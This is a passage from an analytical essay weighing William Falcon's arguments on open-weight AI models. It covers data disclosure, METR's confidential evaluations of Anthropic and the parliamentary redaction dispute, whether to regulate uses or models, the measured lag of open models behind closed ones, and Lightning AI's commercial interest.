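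He could have reconciled the two by separating a description of the data from the data itself. A developer that lists its sources and explains how it filtered them gives a customer's lawyers something to assess without giving competitors the cleaned dataset. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows roughly this when a developer can't share the data. But a copyright holder needs the same list of sources to sue, so this wouldn't remove the fear Falcon described.

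The four models below show how little the different kinds of openness have to do with each other.

| Model | Weights | Account of how it was built | Training data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Withheld | A bare outline | Withheld | Access through OpenAI's products and programming interface |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | On request, for researchers | Architecture and training described | Not released as a set, but described well enough for others to reconstruct | GPL for the code; no commercial use of the weights |
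| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Released | Architecture and training described | Withheld, with sources unnamed | Meta's own licence, with limits on users and uses |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Released | Architecture and training method described | Withheld | MIT, a permissive licence |

The licences became more permissive from LLaMA to Llama 2 to DeepSeek-R1, but the first LLaMA came with the most information about its data. Falcon's 2025 standard separates GPT-4 from the other models but can't distinguish Llama 2 from DeepSeek-R1, because it leaves out the licence. It also doesn't require the training details that mattered in his SimCLR story.

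Falcon's prediction about data held for all sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined in 2026. Mozilla also describes an exception, a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its weights, data and training code. Mozilla uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights unless it states otherwise, much as Falcon does.

The Swiss release doesn't refute Falcon's claim about companies, because a public consortium doesn't have to protect a product from competitors. IBM is a better counterexample. Falcon's host said in 2024 that IBM tells customers exactly what is in its models so that they can trust them, which was just what Falcon had been asking for.

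## Do his arguments hold up in the dispute over open frontier models?

Falcon's complaint about GPT-4 was about safety as well as science. He told VentureBeat that such models could become very dangerous "without people monitoring them", and that a secret one was hard to audit: "It's kind of like a bank that doesn't belong to FINRA."

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Banks have other supervisors, so the example is slightly off. FINRA's examiners review a firm's records, including ones the firm would never publish, and give the firm their findings privately. FINRA announces penalties when it disciplines someone, but customers can't read the examination. A broker can therefore be closely supervised and still keep its methods secret from competitors.

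So the comparison supports inspection more than publication. OpenAI could have met this objection without publishing the details it left out of the GPT-4 report, if it had shown them to an examiner with the power to act on them.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI companies began to try something similar in 2026. That October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the access its own staff have. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors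 or evaluators.

METR had already shown that it would publish unwelcome findings. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

The most informative test came in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential edition that METR read, where it put its best estimate slightly under twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic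 risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Nobody could have found that discrepancy by reading the public report. Downloading Anthropic's models wouldn't have helped much either, because METR was studying how a company works. Outsiders can examine a model when its weights are released, but they learn little from it about what the developer is doing with the next one.

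Readers still had to take much of the result on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in a pilot in the spring. For that pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. How much evidence the public sees from a confidential inspection can therefore depend on what the company considers sensitive.

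A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full November report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In his reply the same day, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), granted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it could still show them to Parliament in confidence, which is the FINRA principle. He asked for a copy by 11 December, though Anthropic was free to refuse.

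SE Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before the access began. A bank's supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also points to METR's staff of about 35, its social ties to people at AI companies, and the free use of models it accepts from those companies. METR's criticisms in May and November count against the suspicion that its staff would go easy on friends, but they don't give METR any power.

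Falcon also wanted outside researchers to be able to suggest fixes, and six people under confidentiality rules can't replace a research community. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers can repeat a test only if someone publishes the method.

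### Should governments regulate uses or models?

In his 2025 interview with DataCamp, Falcon argued that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. He used cars and weapons as examples.

There are good reasons to regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves. The same model can fix a bug or write malware, and a rule about the model can't easily permit one and forbid the other. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. If the law covers uses, legislators also don't have to define a "dangerous model", which is useful because any definition would soon be out of date.

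But his examples don't support leaving the technology alone, because governments regulate cars and guns before anyone misuses them. Besides setting speed limits and punishing shootings, they set standards for brakes and airbags, make manufacturers recall faulty cars, and restrict who may sell guns and which kinds people may own.

Open weights strengthen the case for acting early, because the developer can't recall or change the copies people have downloaded. If a customer uses a closed model to plan an attack, its owner can close the account or change the safeguards for everyone. Safeguards on open models are also easier to remove, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Police can still enforce a law about uses if they can identify the attacker and that person lives somewhere they can make an arrest.

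A developer can also act before release, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. This wouldn't remove all the danger, because hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. But the omission should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, since an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. A government that regulated only how models are used would have no reason to ask for this.

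Defenders of open weights can answer with benefits that Falcon's examples leave out. The people protecting a hospital's network can run an open model on their own machines, without sending details of the network's weaknesses to another company. Businesses also value this control over their data, as well as the lower cost, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Mozilla gives examples of people the market would probably not have served, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal.

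If the most capable models exist only on a few companies' computers, those companies also have the power to decide who may use them, at what price and for what. Mozilla compares this with an earlier attempt by one company to control how people reached the web. Anthropic's refusal to show a parliamentary committee the METR evidence gives some idea of how a company can use such power. Someone worried about misuse can accept all this and still ask whether it justifies releasing every model, since the cassava farmers don't need one that is good at hacking.

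Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have come late. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Congress could have stopped American companies from releasing or hosting such models, but it could not have erased the copies abroad, so a ban would have mainly burdened people who obey the law.

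This is a strong argument against banning models that have already been released, but a much weaker one against testing a new model before release or requiring its developer to filter the training data. Falcon's choice between regulating uses and regulating models leaves out these two measures, which can only work before a model is released.

### Do secrets last?

Falcon thinks secrecy fails anyway. In 2023 he told VentureBeat that OpenAI's image generator had taken a few years to copy, but ChatGPT already had a "pretty good" open equivalent after a few months, so "the time is getting shorter". By 2025 he thought everything eventually becomes open.

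Falcon's two examples from 2023 were weak. OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, but Stable Diffusion didn't come out until August 2022, and he didn't name the open version of ChatGPT. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a much better example because it rivalled OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, and anybody could download it.

In Goldman's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, Falcon argued that open developers had needed only a few techniques for more efficient training, not OpenAI's whole secret recipe. He expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to adopt those techniques within days. He also saw "a world where companies stop using OpenAI at scale".

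Goldman mentions signs that DeepSeek may have trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's o1. If so, a company can lose much of its advantage even if it keeps its secrets, because rivals can train on the answers of a model it sells access to. It would also mean that DeepSeek depended on OpenAI's model, and this kind of copying can help a company catch up without putting it ahead.

By 2026 several groups had measured how far behind open models were. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source* carries Hugging Face's estimate, and Mozilla collects the others.

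| Measure | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks, combined on one scale | 5 points on 1 September 2026; on average 8 points, or about four months |
| Mozilla's fit to METR data | The length of task a model completes half the time | About 4.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from a set of tests | 3 points in September 2026, with closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four |
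| Hugging Face, Fall 2026 | Open models against the proprietary frontier | 2 to 5 months |

Mozilla's own figure takes some explaining. METR times how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks

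$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long as the best open one can. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which would put an open model at about seven. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, but this is too generous to both, since the measure allows a model to fail half the time.

Mozilla also finds that open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its analysis a simplified reproduction, which is weak support for that projection. A developer who learns partly from the leader's outputs may also find the last part of the gap the hardest to close.

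The gap, four months on average, also varies widely between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's closed Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider still when models had to find several facts scattered through a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

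A bigger limitation of all the measurements is that they cover only models the public can use. In its spring pilot, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, which don't appear in public rankings. So the gap between the models anyone can download and those the leading companies have is probably longer than four months.

Falcon was broadly right that leads in capability are short-lived, but less right about secrets. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or training data, and other developers surpassed the model without those details. Mozilla's review of missing data recipes found that most of the open models that caught up also have incomplete disclosures.

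There is also no guarantee that developers will keep releasing weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them from Chinese companies. The tenth was OpenAI's gpt-oss, a partial return by the company Falcon had accused of divorcing itself from the community. If a few Chinese companies stopped giving their models away, the gap could widen quickly.

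His prediction about companies leaving OpenAI is harder to judge. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter in August 2026, but that counts only traffic through one service. In Mozilla's developer survey, half of respondents used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Most of the developers who used open models seem to have added them to closed ones rather than switched.

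If open models trail closed ones by about four months, withholding a dangerous model's weights gives society about four months, so secrecy is a poor long-term safeguard. But the short lead is also a problem for Falcon's view of regulation, because whatever the best closed models can do now, for good or ill, will probably be downloadable by spring. Governments would have to prepare for that, and waiting to prosecute misuse would do little to prepare them.

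Falcon also told Goldman that the United States would probably be further ahead in AI if OpenAI hadn't "gone dark" about its research. He added that OpenAI would then have been a smaller company, and that "China would be just as far ahead". Nobody can test this, but if he is right, openness speeds up everyone, and people who think AI is already moving too fast won't see that as a benefit.

### Falcon's stake in the argument

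Falcon contrasted himself with critics who worked for OpenAI's rivals, telling VentureBeat in 2023, "My company is not competitive with OpenAI. So we don't really care." He was right in the narrow sense that Lightning AI sold tools and had no chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. But a company can still benefit when its customers choose one product over another, even if it makes neither.

A bank that wants an AI assistant for its staff could use an OpenAI model through its API and pay OpenAI for each request. It could instead download a DeepSeek model's weights for free, but it would then need chips to run the model and software to manage it. Lightning AI sells that software. In a 2025 article, Goldman noted that customers could train and deploy DeepSeek's models on Lightning AI's platform, and Falcon imagined companies giving up on OpenAI.

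The interest grew in January 2026, when Lightning AI completed its merger with the data-centre company Voltage Park. Falcon told the Super Data Science Podcast that Lightning had never sold computing power before. Its customers bought computing power elsewhere and connected Lightning's software to it, and the company lost many deals because it couldn't find enough chips. The merged company owns and operates more than 35,000 chips, according to Lightning AI. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Voltage Park, put the merged company's value at over $2.5 billion.

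Lightning AI also announced that the combined company's annual recurring revenue had risen from $18 million in 2024 to more than $500 million. It gave no breakdown, so the share that comes from running open models isn't public. Its product chief, Saurabh Giri, said customers now get software for running models "bundled for free". A company that gives away the software and rents out the chips earns more when customers use the chips for longer.

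Falcon's income doesn't depend entirely on open models. Lightning AI also rents chips for training, and its customers include Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and what Falcon calls frontier labs. A developer that keeps its weights private needs chips as much as one that releases them. Misha Laskin, who runs the open-model developer Reflection AI, endorsed the merger in the company's announcement, citing fast infrastructure for frontier research, which would serve a closed lab equally well.

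Falcon said on the podcast that he was "an open source person by nature" but still had to make the company profitable and take it public.

An interest like this is a reason to check what he says, especially where listeners have only his word for it or where he chooses the examples, but it can't make a sound argument unsound. Falcon's business doesn't change the measured gap between open and closed models or the discrepancy METR found in Anthropic's figures. He has also said things that don't help his business, such as that OpenAI was entitled to protect its models and that many large companies were afraid to use open ones. The other parties have interests too. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to keep out information that could help other developers.

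Falcon's commercial interest deserves more weight on regulation than on any other subject. A ban on open weights could have stopped Lightning AI from hosting some of the models its customers run, while a law that punished only misuse would have cost it little. Regulation is also the subject on which he has offered the least evidence, and his analogies with cars and weapons at least partly support the opposite view.
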